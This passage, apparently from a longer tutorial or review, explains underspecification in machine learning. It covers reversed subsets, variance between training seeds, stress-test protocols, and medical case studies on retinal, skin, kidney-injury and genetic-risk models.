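A reversal found by searching thousands of examples may mean little. Suppose two models are tested on the same held-out pictures, with no shift. Both are right on 75% of the pictures, only model A is right on 15%, only model B is right on 5%, and both are wrong on the last 5%. Overall, A scores 90% and B scores 80%. But if a researcher drops the pictures that only A gets right, B scores 94% on the remaining 85% of the data and A scores 88%. A reversed subset can therefore be very large without any spurious cue.

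With only two models, such a subset might just reflect their individual mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by measuring the final correlation on models that were not used in the search. The reversal on chest X-rays also persisted, though more weakly, when the search and the final test used different families of networks. Something about the selected X-rays must therefore favour weaker models in general. Random subsets of the same size still showed the upward trend, and in most cases so did subsets of the examples least similar to the training data.

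These checks use new models but the same images. They do not show that the reversal would appear among new patients, or how a doctor could recognise the patients it affects. In the available records, the selected X-rays look much like the rest. Of the selected X-rays, 39% had no abnormality, against 38% overall, and 68% were labelled with a less common category of pleural condition, affecting the lining of the lungs, against 61% overall.

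Wrong or inconsistent labels could also produce a reversed subset, because a better model's predictions will differ from wrong labels more consistently. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing a correlation near zero on the examples models most often misclassify. Their figures are less clear for chest X-rays, where the correlation was −0.44 on the 7,500 most misclassified images, though this is still far from the −0.98 on the 7,500 images selected with OODSelect.

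Better evidence comes from vision-language models, which can classify images from written descriptions without training on these datasets. On the selected chest X-rays, these models showed an upward trend, with a correlation of 0.94. If wrong labels fully explained the reversal, the better vision-language models should have scored worse too. The reversal therefore probably depends on something models learn from the training hospitals, such as a spurious cue or a local labelling habit. This inference is tentative because the vision-language models may have seen these public images in training.

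Other methods also produce reversed subsets. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work by Kaplun and colleagues, who assembled CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of pictures on which better classifiers do worse. A useful further control would be to run OODSelect on held-out data from P. If it found equally large reversed subsets there, the reversal would be weak evidence about distribution shift. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that the upward trend "can be" an artefact of averaging, where another version has "is often".

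### Different models and copies of one model

Copies of one model can differ widely and unpredictably even when the trend across many models is tight, because R² measures scatter around the line relative to total variation. That variation is very large when a study includes models ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks.

Suppose accuracy on the shifted data has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across all the models, and individual models deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then

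R² = 1 − 1.5²/15² = 0.99

If six copies of one model differ only in their training seed and deviate from the line by the same typical amount, the best and worst will usually be about 4 points apart on the shifted data. If their held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points and the line has a slope of 1, the line accounts for less than 1% of the variation between them. Held-out accuracy would then be almost useless for choosing between the copies, even though it would be excellent for choosing between a weak model and a strong one.

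How far models typically deviate from the fitted line depends on the shift. With the same total variation, an R² of 0.997, as for CIFAR-10.2, gives a typical deviation of about 0.8 points, while an R² of 0.881, as for the pretrained wildlife networks, gives about 5 points. These figures are illustrative, because Miller and colleagues fitted their lines on the probit scale. Part of the deviation may also be chance variation from a finite test set, which some researchers think explains most of the differences between seeds.

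Across a wide range of speech recognisers, those that make fewer errors on audiobooks may well make fewer errors on volunteers' recordings too. That would help a developer decide which kind of recogniser to build. But the developer still has to deploy one particular copy, and audiobook errors would give little help in choosing among the six recognisers described earlier, which nearly tied on audiobooks but not on volunteers' recordings.

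## Stress tests and the retraining protocol

To check whether its dose program can handle a broken scale, the hospital would first have to make this a requirement. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* compares a requirement to a contract for how the predictor must behave in use. A stress test checks for breaches of that contract. A single failure shows that the predictor breaks the contract, but a pass shows only that it kept the contract on the inputs tested.

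The requirement that a program "copes with a broken scale" is too vague for any program to clearly fail it. A testable version specifies the inputs, a measurement and a limit. For example, it could require the dose to be within 10% of the right dose when the bed scale reads zero. The program then prescribes *a* mg per kilogram instead of 2, so *a* must lie between 1.8 and 2.2. Of the three programs described earlier, only the one with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 passes.

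Suppose the hospital adds the same requirement for the ward scale, so that b must also lie between 1.8 and 2.2. Every program of this form that fits the records has a + b = 2, so retraining cannot produce one that meets both requirements. The hospital could have worked this out by hand before training anything. It needs a different kind of program, perhaps one that ignores a reading of zero.

### Three kinds of stress test

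D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations.

A stratified evaluation measures the risk separately in each subgroup. If A is an attribute such as age group or lighting, the risk in the subgroup with A = a is

R_P(f | A = a) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y) | A = a]

Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs show a scene in daylight and 100 show one at dusk. One copy of a classifier is wrong on 5% of the daylight photographs and 35% of the dusk photographs, and another is wrong on 8% of each. Both have an overall error rate of 8%, but only the second meets a requirement of at most 15% errors in any light. This test needs no new data because the examples still come from P, but it does require a record of the lighting in each photograph. Results for small groups are also imprecise. With 100 dusk photographs, the 35% error rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage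 points.

A shifted evaluation measures the risk on a new distribution P′ that differs from P in some chosen way:

R_P′(f) = E_P′[loss(f(X), Y)]

Testers can collect such data elsewhere, as Zech and colleagues did with the X-rays from Indiana, or make them by altering held-out examples. P′ isolates one change that might occur in the deployment distribution Q, and is rarely the same as Q. In the colour-and-shape example, where both cues are right in 90% of training pictures, suppose a tester gives every picture one of the two colours at random. A copy that follows colour is now right 50% of the time, a copy that follows shape is right 90% of the time, and a copy that chooses at random when the cues conflict is right 70% of the time.

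A contrastive evaluation compares predictions on matched inputs. The tester takes a base input xᵢ and applies several transformations to it, which gives the matched set

zᵢ = (T₁(xᵢ), T₂(xᵢ), …, T_m(xᵢ))

and then measures how much the predictions differ within each set. If the transformations should leave the label unchanged, any disagreement means that at least one prediction is wrong. The moles that Winkler and colleagues photographed with and without ink were matched sets of this kind. For the dose program, a tester could enter the same 70 kg patient twice, once with both scales working and once with the bed scale at zero. The dose falls by 70b mg, which is 0, 70 or 140 mg for the three programs.

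Contrastive tests can attribute a change in the prediction to one feature, whereas a drop in average accuracy on shifted data could have many causes. Contrastive tests often need no labels. But a program that prescribed 100 mg to everybody would pass a test that checks only whether the dose stays the same, so a contrastive test is useful only alongside a test of accuracy. The transformation also has to change only what the tester intends, which cropping the ink out of the mole pictures did not do, because it removed other surroundings too.

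### Retraining with new seeds

A stress test on a single predictor shows whether that predictor meets a requirement. To find out whether the pipeline reliably produces predictors that meet it, D'Amour and colleagues test several copies:

1. Choose the requirements and a stress test for each.
2. Train several copies with the same pipeline, changing only the random seed. For a pretrained network, changing the fine-tuning seed is enough.
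3. Check that the copies have practically equal held-out scores.
4. Run every stress test on every copy.
5. Compare the spread of the stress-test results with the spread of the held-out results.

D'Amour and Heller judge the spread of the copies' scores in three ways, one of which is its size. They plot each copy's distance from the average score in units of the standard deviation of the held-out scores. A copy at −5 on a stress test is five times as far below the average as copies typically are from it on held-out data.

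Another question is whether the copies' held-out scores predict their stress-test results. If they do, ordinary validation is enough to choose between the copies, and a developer can deploy the one with the best held-out score.

The last question is whether the differences are systematic. Two copies might each make scattered, unrelated mistakes, or one might repeatedly get the same kind of input wrong, such as pictures with misleading colour. In the second case, the copies have apparently learned different rules, and the difference will show up again on new data.

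### Are the differences only noise?

A serious objection is that a spread in scores between seeds may be luck. Two equally good copies of a model will rarely get the same score on a finite test set, because each gets slightly different examples wrong.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

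Jordan then divided the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the copies that did well on one half should also have done well on the other, but they hardly did. The copies that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best copy on the first half was no better than average on the second.

To measure how much the copies really differ, he derived an estimate of the variance in their true error rates, meaning their error rates on the whole distribution behind the test set:

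σ² = n/(n − 1) × [V − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n)/n²]

Here n is the number of test examples and V is the variance between copies in their error rate on the test set. Each vᵢ is the variance between copies on example i, where a mistake counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. If a share pᵢ of the copies get example i wrong, then vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The sum of the vᵢ, divided by n², is the variance the test scores would have if mistakes on different examples were independent. If some copies really are worse, a copy that is wrong on one example is more likely to be wrong on another. V is then larger than this sum divided by n², and the estimator measures the excess. Jordan proved that the estimator is right on average for any measure of loss.

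For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, unrelated mistakes would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The estimated true standard deviation is about 0.033 points. The method can also detect real differences. After only 4 passes through the data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, unrelated mistakes would have produced 0.22, and the estimated true standard deviation was about 0.52.

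There is a shortcut for tasks with two classes. Jordan relies on an earlier finding that if, say, 30% of copies call a certain group of pictures "cat", about 30% of those pictures really are cats. In a group where a share q of copies answer "cat", the error rate is then 2q(1 − q) and the variance on each picture is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. The noise in the test score therefore has a variance of about

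error rate / 2n

This formula very closely fitted 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. For copies that are wrong 10% of the time, it gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points from noise alone on 1,000 test examples, so the best and worst of ten equally good copies would typically differ by about 2 points.

Jordan's results are different on shifted data. He trained 1,000 copies of a larger network on ImageNet and applied the estimator to five test sets.

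| Test set | True standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation pictures | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected in a similar way | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renderings | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

The objection therefore holds for held-out data but not for these shifts. The part that holds supports the case for underspecification, because the copies are even closer to a tie on P than their test scores suggest. Jordan considers the increase under shift unexplained but points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They studied a simple classifier and found that a shift to inputs unlike any in the training data exposes the influence of the starting weights. The dose program is a small example, since the records never change a − b but a broken scale makes its value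 matter.

A standard deviation of 0.257 points is still small. Jordan calculates that among 50 copies, some pair will usually differ by more than one point on the sketches, and many developers could accept that. Real variation between seeds can be much larger, as it was among the six speech recognisers described earlier. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* checked for noise in a related measure, how unequally those recognisers treated different accents, by enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219.

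Copies can also differ on P itself. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT, 1,000 times each, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The true standard deviation across copies was about 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. The larger model's copies would fail step 3 of the protocol, so a developer should choose among them by held-out score first, because here a better score indicates a better model.

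Noise matters most for the size criterion. If a developer has 50,000 held-out pictures but only 1,000 for a stress test of similar difficulty, equally good copies would show about seven times as much spread on the stress test, purely because it is smaller. Developers should compare estimates of the true spread, or at least use test sets of similar size.

The same problem affects comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* adds the variance between seeds, δ², to the usual uncertainty from a finite test set:

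SE² = SE²_test + δ²_A + δ²_B

If δ is 1 point for both methods, the standard error of the difference stays above 1.4 points however large the test set, so a one-point advantage for method A is weak evidence that A is better when each method was trained only once. But the estimates behind that 1 point came from test sets of 16 to 188 patients. By Jordan's formula, the accuracies of equally good classifiers that are wrong 10% of the time would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points on 100 patients. The comparison is rough because the estimates are for measures other than accuracy, but much of the supposed variance between seeds could be test-set noise counted a second time. According to the paper, the variance should be smaller on larger test sets.

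### Ten copies of a wildlife classifier

Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a classifier that identifies animals in photographs, using training data with no night pictures. The developer then tests each copy on 1,000 held-out daytime pictures and 1,000 night pictures. To meet the requirement, a copy must make at most 200 errors on the night pictures.

| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
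|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by day | 71 | 75 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 85 | 89 |
| Errors at night | 225 | 165 | 210 | 150 | 250 | 195 | 235 | 175 | 205 | 190 |

Five copies meet the requirement and five do not. To separate real differences from noise, the developer counts how many copies got each picture wrong.

| Copies that got the picture wrong | Day pictures | Night pictures | Variance per picture |
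|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 610 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 150 | 0.178 |
| 5 | 60 | 140 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

With only ten copies, each variance needs a divisor of 9 instead of 10, so a picture that k copies got wrong has a variance of k(10 − k)/90. Error counts are easier to work with than error rates because they avoid the division by n².

By day, the error counts have a variance of 26.4. Unrelated mistakes would give 50 × 0.178 + 60 × 0.278 = 25.6. The excess is about 0.9, and its square root is about 0.9 errors in 1,000 pictures, or 0.09 percentage points. At night, the variance is 994 and unrelated mistakes account for only 150 × 0.178 + 140 × 0.278 = 65.6. The excess is about 929, which gives a true standard deviation of 30 errors, or 3 percentage points. (The factor n/(n − 1) is 1.001 and makes no practical difference.)

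Ten copies give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% range for the true value is about 2 to 6 points at night, and its upper end is 0.8 points by day. The copies still clearly differ more at night than by day.

Day scores don't help in choosing a copy. Their correlation with the night scores is −0.03. Copy 1 has the best day score but fails the requirement, while copy 10 has the worst and meets it. Ten copies are too few to rule out a weak relationship, since a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But a weak relationship would be of little use, because the differences in day scores are almost entirely noise.

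The large excess at night also suggests that the differences are systematic, since it arises only when a copy's mistakes are correlated. The developer should look at the pictures that copy 5 gets wrong and copy 4 gets right to see what they have in common.

The calculation assumes that the test pictures are independent. If a camera took twenty pictures of the same deer, a copy that failed on one would probably fail on the others, and the estimator would wrongly count this as a real difference in quality. The developer would have to treat each group of related pictures as a single example.

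### What the copies and tests leave out

Ten copies are a tiny sample of F*. According to *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), disagreement measured on a sample of near-optimal models understates the disagreement in the full set. This is clearest for ambiguity, the share of examples on which at least two models disagree, because adding a model can never lower it, whereas it could raise or lower an average over copies.

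Developers can find more models without retraining. One method, adversarial weight perturbation, adjusts a trained network's weights to push its prediction on one example towards each possible answer while keeping the overall loss within the allowed margin. Another method, dropout, switches off random parts of a trained network and keeps the versions that stay within the margin. Dropout ran 20 to 5,000 times faster than retraining and the other methods in the paper's comparison. These models show what the data permit, but the original pipeline might never return any of them.

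Using more kinds of randomness may not widen the sample much. For fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, Jordan found that varying only the starting weights, the data order or the random alterations of training pictures gave as much variance in accuracy as varying all three. When he kept the seed fixed and multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test pictures after 128 passes through the data, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. The sources of randomness did differ when training was short, and Apicella and colleagues also found differences between them in other networks and datasets.

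Results on one stress test also poorly predict results on another. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between stress tests in their image and language experiments. Jordan compared his 1,000 ImageNet networks on every pair of the five test sets, and R² was below 0.01 for every pair except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like pictures and had an R² of 0.14. Noise can hide a correlation, but the differences between networks on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch were not just noise, and R² for that pair was still only 0.001. A developer who picks the network that performs best on drawings should therefore expect no benefit on objects in odd positions.

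It is hard for stress tests to cover everything that matters. A predictor that has to work under ten conditions, each either present or absent, faces 1,024 combinations, and most will never have their own test. Testers also can't test a requirement that nobody has thought of. For example, a tester would have had no reason to single out the chest X-rays on which better models did worse.

D'Amour and Heller expect stress testing to need repeated revision because both the requirements and the world keep changing. Stress tests also need fresh data, because a developer who keeps adjusting the pipeline until it passes a fixed test has turned that test into a validation set.

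### Measuring the shift instead of its effect

A more convenient approach would be to measure how far new inputs have moved from the training data and investigate only the large shifts. This needs no labels or list of requirements. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, November 2026) tested this idea on traffic forecasts.

The stress tests applied two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without further training, to three collections of road-sensor readings. In each collection, the tests compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter hours, and one group of sensors with another, making nine shifts in total. The main measure of a shift's severity was the Wasserstein-1 distance, which for single readings amounts to sorting each set from lowest to highest and averaging the gaps between readings of the same rank. The other measures were the difference in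 means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

The models' errors fell in seven of the nine shifts. The move from rush hour to quieter hours had the largest Wasserstein distance in every collection, yet errors dropped by 28% to 55%. In the San Diego data, the move from weekdays to weekends was the mildest shift by all three measures, but Chronos-2's error rose by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%, which is within the margin of error for TimesFM.

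The rank correlation between severity and harm was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Nine shifts are too few to establish that severe shifts do less harm, and the negative correlation is partly due to quiet traffic being easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured harm relative to a simple historical average, the correlation was 0.02, and the distances were not useful for predicting harm under either measure.

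Their explanation is that both models rescale the recent readings by their own mean and standard deviation before forecasting, and reverse the rescaling afterwards. For any a > 0 and any b, this gives

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

If every reading rises by 100 vehicles, so does the forecast, and the error stays the same, but the Wasserstein distance is 100. This seems to explain only part of the negative correlation, because the correlation was still negative (−0.56) when the distance was computed on the rescaled readings. All three measures also ignore the order of the readings, which a forecaster depends on.

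The study covers only traffic and two models, but results from other kinds of data are similar. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that, for a model that reads tissue images, detectors recognised the shift at new sites but did not reliably indicate whether performance would suffer. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined a model for tabular data and counted a shift as harmful only if accuracy fell by more than √(ln 20 / N), a drop that chance would produce at most 5% of the time. The threshold is 4.8 percentage points for N = 1,280 examples. In a dataset on adults' incomes, the inputs changed substantially but accuracy rose.

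Distance may be more informative when the datasets differ greatly. Bishi and colleagues cite a comparison across separate time-series datasets in which the correlation between distance and loss exceeded 0.60. Within the San Diego data, the contents of the training set were a much better guide to error. The researchers trained another forecaster, Graph WaveNet, on two samples of equal size. Its average weekend error was 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes when the sample contained only weekdays and 15.4 when it included weekends. A list of conditions missing from the training data is therefore probably a better starting point for choosing stress tests than a measure of distance.

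## Retinal, skin, kidney and genetic-risk models put to the test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes four medical experiments. Three tested models on a camera type, hospital routine or human ancestry missing from their training data, and the fourth compared patients with different skin types. The figures below come from the 2020 preprint. The abstract of the 2022 journal version still lists medical imaging, risk prediction from health records and genomics among its evidence.

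| What the model predicts | Predictors compared | How they differed | Requirement tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, from retinal photographs | 10 | Fine-tuning seed | Works on a camera absent from training |
| Skin conditions, from photographs | 10 | Fine-tuning seed | Equally reliable for every skin type |
| Acute kidney injury, from health records | 15 | Seed and type of network | Does not depend on the hospital's routine |
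| Pressure inside the eye, from genetic variants | 1,000 | Choice among similar variants | Works for people outside the British group |

D'Amour and Heller describe the two imaging pipelines as research versions, intended as precursors of medical products and validated only on randomly held-out data. The results are therefore stronger evidence about this kind of validation than about products that had to pass further checks.

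### A camera missing from the training set

A clinic will run a retinal screening program on whatever camera it owns. To test how an unfamiliar camera affects performance, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network with different random seeds. They compared the copies on a standard test set of 3,712 photographs and on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera type (z = 2.47, one-sided p ≈ 0.007).

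Because the new camera's test set is much smaller, noise alone would make the standard deviation on it about 3.6 times as large. A simple comparison of the two standard deviations would include this effect. The z-value is therefore good evidence that the scores varied more, but it shows a real difference between the copies only if the test also accounted for the difference in test-set size.

Copies that were similarly calibrated on the familiar cameras were calibrated differently on the new one. Every copy was given the same 287 photographs with the same labels, so the mix of patients cannot explain a gap between two copies' predicted risks. The gap would matter in a clinic that refers everyone above a fixed predicted risk, because a patient's referral could depend on which copy the clinic used. With so few photographs, though, the size of the gap is uncertain.

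Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) ran a near-replication in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They trained four copies of a small network, differing only in seed, on 2,930 photographs from APTOS, a public collection from several clinics and cameras. They then tested the copies on 366 held-out APTOS photographs and on 1,744 from Messidor-2, a separate collection taken with a single type of camera. They mainly measured agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

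The copies averaged 0.882 on APTOS, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and 0.410 on Messidor-2, with a standard deviation of 0.057. Four copies give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, but a sixfold difference would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Test-set noise is also an unlikely explanation, because for the copy that Boumeshed and colleagues examined most closely, the margin of error due to the choice of photographs was only 1.4 times as wide on Messidor-2 as on APTOS. That copy had the lowest APTOS score of the four and the highest Messidor-2 score.

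Messidor-2 contains 457 photographs that should lead to a referral. The best copy flagged 160 and the worst about 73, so a developer's arbitrary choice of seed could more than halve the number found.

Even the best copy would be unacceptable for screening. All four lost about half their agreement with the reference grades, and the average drop was eight times the spread between copies on Messidor-2. The copies therefore share most of the failure, and choosing a better seed would not fix it.

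Part of the shared failure came from badly placed thresholds. In the closely examined copy, the best referral threshold was a predicted probability of 0.187 on APTOS but 0.007 on Messidor-2. Refitting the thresholds with Messidor-2 labels raised the copy's agreement from 0.455 to 0.583, still far below the APTOS level. Its AUC for referable disease, which does not depend on the threshold, also fell from 0.984 to 0.795. The two datasets may also use different grading rules, and the study could not separate the effect of these from the effects of cameras and patients. Structural misalignment may thus explain the shared failure, with underspecification adding the differences between copies.

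When the researchers prepared the Messidor-2 images without a contrast-enhancement step, the same copy's agreement fell from 0.455 to 0.326, a drop of more than twice the standard deviation between seeds. When they retrained with the same recipe and seed in a separate session, they got 0.442 instead of 0.455, so fixing the seed evidently did not make training fully reproducible.

A similar pattern appears in *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, which tested a network that outlines growths in images of the bowel. The study measured how closely the network's outlines overlapped with reference outlines, where 1 is perfect. Across five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.005 and 0.006 on two familiar datasets, and 0.014 and 0.020 on two datasets from elsewhere. Average overlap also fell from about 0.92 on the familiar datasets to 0.765 and 0.744 on the others. Harder images tend to produce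 more scatter even between equally good copies of a network, so some of the increase in standard deviation could be noise.

### Skin types

A model that recognises skin conditions should be about as reliable on dark skin as on pale skin. Overall accuracy can hide a difference between groups, as in the example of the daylight and dusk photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a dermatology network and compared their accuracy within each skin type. The usual scale has six types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest), based on skin tone and reaction to sunlight. The copies had similar overall accuracy but appeared to vary more within some types, including II and IV.

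Small groups produce noisier scores, so the researchers ran a permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate how much the scores would vary by chance. Scores for type IV varied more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03), while the variation for type II was well within the expected range (p = 0.29).

These p-values were exploratory, and 0.03 is weak evidence when several groups have been examined. If the copies did not really differ, the smaller of two independent p-values would be 0.03 or lower about 6% of the time. With six tests, one for each skin type, that figure rises to about 17%. D'Amour and Heller present the skin result about as firmly as the retinal one in their 2021 summary, which seems too strong.

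The skin types are uncertain because, as D'Amour and Heller explain, laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from existing photographs and may have made mistakes. Random mistakes would mix the groups and make real differences harder to find, so the result for type II is not good evidence that the copies treat those patients alike. Mistakes related to lighting could instead create misleading differences, by grouping photographs that are difficult for some copies for reasons other than skin type.

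If the type IV result is real, a hospital could choose between two copies with the same overall accuracy and unknowingly get the one that misdiagnoses more patients with that skin type. A larger test set with more reliable skin-type labels would help to settle this. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* warns that variation between seeds may remain substantial within subgroups even on large test sets, and in November 2025 it called for large-scale experiments to find out.

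### Kidney alarms and the hospital's timetable

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors recognise mainly by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of 703,782 patients to build models that predict it up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 recurrent networks, which process a record in time order and carry information forward from earlier steps, using five random seeds for each of three network types (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM).

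The requirement was that the alarms should depend on the patient's physiology and not on when staff take blood or which tests they order. Hospital records mix the two together:

| Time of day | Rate of kidney injury, all time points | Creatinine tests | Rate of kidney injury where there was a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 am | 2.2% | 332,743 | 6.2% |
| 6 am to noon | 2.2% | 320,068 | 5.4% |
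| Noon to 6 pm | 2.3% | 89,379 | 8.8% |
| 6 pm to midnight | 2.4% | 67,765 | 9.2% |

The overall rate hardly changes during the day, but four in five creatinine tests take place before noon. Many of those are presumably routine, whereas a doctor who orders a test in the evening probably has a reason to worry. The time of a test can therefore reveal something about a doctor's judgement, as can ink marks on a mole.

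This cue would lose much of its value if the hospital changed its timetable. If staff moved all the tests from the 6 am to noon window into the afternoon, the rate of kidney injury among patients tested in the afternoon would fall from 8.8% to about 6.2%, because the urgent tests would be mixed with routine ones. A model that had learned to treat an afternoon test as a warning sign would overestimate the risk.

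D'Amour and colleagues built two stress tests by altering the held-out records. The first changed the recorded time of day. The second also removed blood results outside CHEM-7, a standard panel of seven tests that includes creatinine, wherever a record contained a creatinine result.

They scored the networks by a measure that combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of cases that the alarms catch. Higher scores are better. Averaging their figures over the five seeds and the four time windows gives:

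| Type of network | Original records | Time changed and blood results removed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRU | 35.65 | 33.70 | 1.9 |
| UGRNN | 35.57 | 34.35 | 1.2 |
| LSTM | 36.39 | 34.99 | 1.4 |

SRU networks scored only slightly higher than UGRNN networks on the original records. After both changes, every UGRNN network scored higher overall than every SRU network. A developer choosing between the two types by held-out score could not have foreseen this.

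The seed mattered less than the type of network. Among the five LSTM networks, the gap between the best and the worst in any one time window was 0.2 to 0.3 points on the original records and 0.4 to 0.5 points after both changes. Across all 15 networks, the overall gap after both changes was 1.74 points, so most of it came from differences between types. Noise is unlikely to explain those differences because the test data contain millions of time points, although many of them come from the same patients.

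The scores differed by half a point, but the alarms for individual patients changed more. The researchers compared two LSTM networks that differed only in their random seed. For creatinine tests taken between 6 am and noon, they moved the recorded time to the afternoon and removed blood results outside CHEM-7. The table shows the number of time points at which each network's decision changed.

| Change in the alarm | Network 1 | Network 2 | Both networks |
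|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm disappeared | 1,616 | 1,694 | 700 |
| New alarm appeared | 278 | 297 | 49 |

The two networks' totals are close, but the time points are mostly different. Both networks lost their alarms at 27% of the time points where at least one did, and both gained alarms at 9% of the time points where at least one did. Across all 16 combinations of original and altered time window, the overlap ranged from 19% to 27% for lost alarms and from 6% to 14% for new ones. A hospital that changed its routine could therefore stop receiving warnings about some patients, and the seed would partly determine which ones.

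The changes were rare, with Network 1's decision changing in 1,894 of the 320,068 tests in that time window (0.6%). Most of its lost alarms seem to have come from the missing blood results. It lost 1,279 alarms when the results were missing but the time stayed in the same window, and 1,616 when the time also moved to the afternoon. Those blood results can contain real information about a patient's health, so an alarm that depends on them is not necessarily a mistake.

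The small overlap also does not prove that the two networks relied on the clock to different degrees. A small change in predicted risk alters the decision only if the risk was already close to the alarm threshold, and two networks will disagree somewhat about which patients are close to it, even on the unchanged records. Some of the apparent effect of the stress test is therefore probably ordinary predictive multiplicity. The comparison also covers only one pair of networks.

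### A kidney model without timestamps

In the preliminary timestamp experiment mentioned earlier, D'Amour and colleagues retrained an LSTM network without the timestamp. It scored 0.368 on held-out patients, while the networks that had the timestamp scored between 0.346 and 0.366. With only one retrained network, a lead of 0.002 over the best of them is not evidence that removing the timestamp helped, but there was no sign that it hurt performance either.

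However, the network's internal state still contained information about the time of day. The researchers added a small extra output to predict the time of day from that state, without letting it influence the rest of the training, and its predictions were correct in 85% of cases. Deleting the timestamp left much of the same information in place because other parts of the record, such as the number of blood results, also differ between the first and second halves of the day.

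The experiment therefore shows that the timestamp was redundant, but not whether the time of day was. Evening tests are more often associated with kidney injury in these records. If removing every trace of the time lowered the held-out score, the problem would be at least partly structural. Deleting the timestamp also doesn't guarantee that the alarms will remain reliable under a new timetable, since the network may infer the old routine from the remaining data.

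### Genetic variants that stand in for one another

Overlapping information also causes the ambiguity in the genetic experiment. A polygenic risk score adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Variants that lie close together are often inherited together (linkage disequilibrium), so several can carry nearly the same information. Developers commonly sort these variants into clusters and keep one from each.

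D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the fluid pressure inside the eye, which doctors consider when assessing glaucoma risk. They found 4,054 genetic variants associated with eye pressure and sorted them into 129 clusters. Standard software supplied one set of 129 index variants, one to represent each cluster. The researchers created another 999 sets by picking one variant at random from each cluster.

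They then trained a linear regression on each of the 1,000 sets, together with age, sex and body-mass index. The training data came from 82,309 people in a British group, which the researchers defined by genetic similarity to people who described themselves as British. They tested the predictors on 9,662 other people from this group and on 14,898 people outside it, whom they called "non-British".

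A simplified case with one cluster shows what can go wrong. Suppose variant A changes eye pressure by β, while variant B has no effect but often occurs together with A. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be r_P in the training population and r_Q in another population. A regression that uses B instead of A gives it the weight βr_P. In the other population, this lowers the average squared error, compared with leaving the cluster out, by

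β²(2r_P r_Q − r_P²)

If the correlation is 0.9 in both populations, B provides 81% of the benefit that A would. If it is 0.9 in the training population but 0.45 in the other, B provides no benefit, and below 0.45 it makes the predictions worse. British data contain little evidence of which stand-ins will stay useful in other populations.

In the actual experiment, the prediction errors were larger outside the British group and varied much more with the choice of variants. The rank correlation between the predictors' results on the two test sets was only 0.135 (0.131 in the supplement). The index variants did better than the other choices on the British test set but not outside it. Choosing the predictor that did best on the British test set would therefore hardly have helped to find a good one for other people.

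Most predictors still did somewhat better in the non-British group than a model that used only age, sex and body-mass index, but the improvement varied widely. For a patient in that group, the value of a genetic score could depend on which of several similar variants a developer happened to keep. Retraining with new random seeds would probably not have revealed this. The penalised regression has only one solution for a given set of variants, so nearly all the ambiguity comes from the choice of variants.

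The evidence is stronger here than in the skin experiment. There were 1,000 predictors, and the wider spread occurred in the larger test set, so a shortage of test data cannot explain it. The low correlation needs more caution, because the predictors differed little on the British test set and noise could have changed their ranking. But if half of the variation on that test set were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.19.

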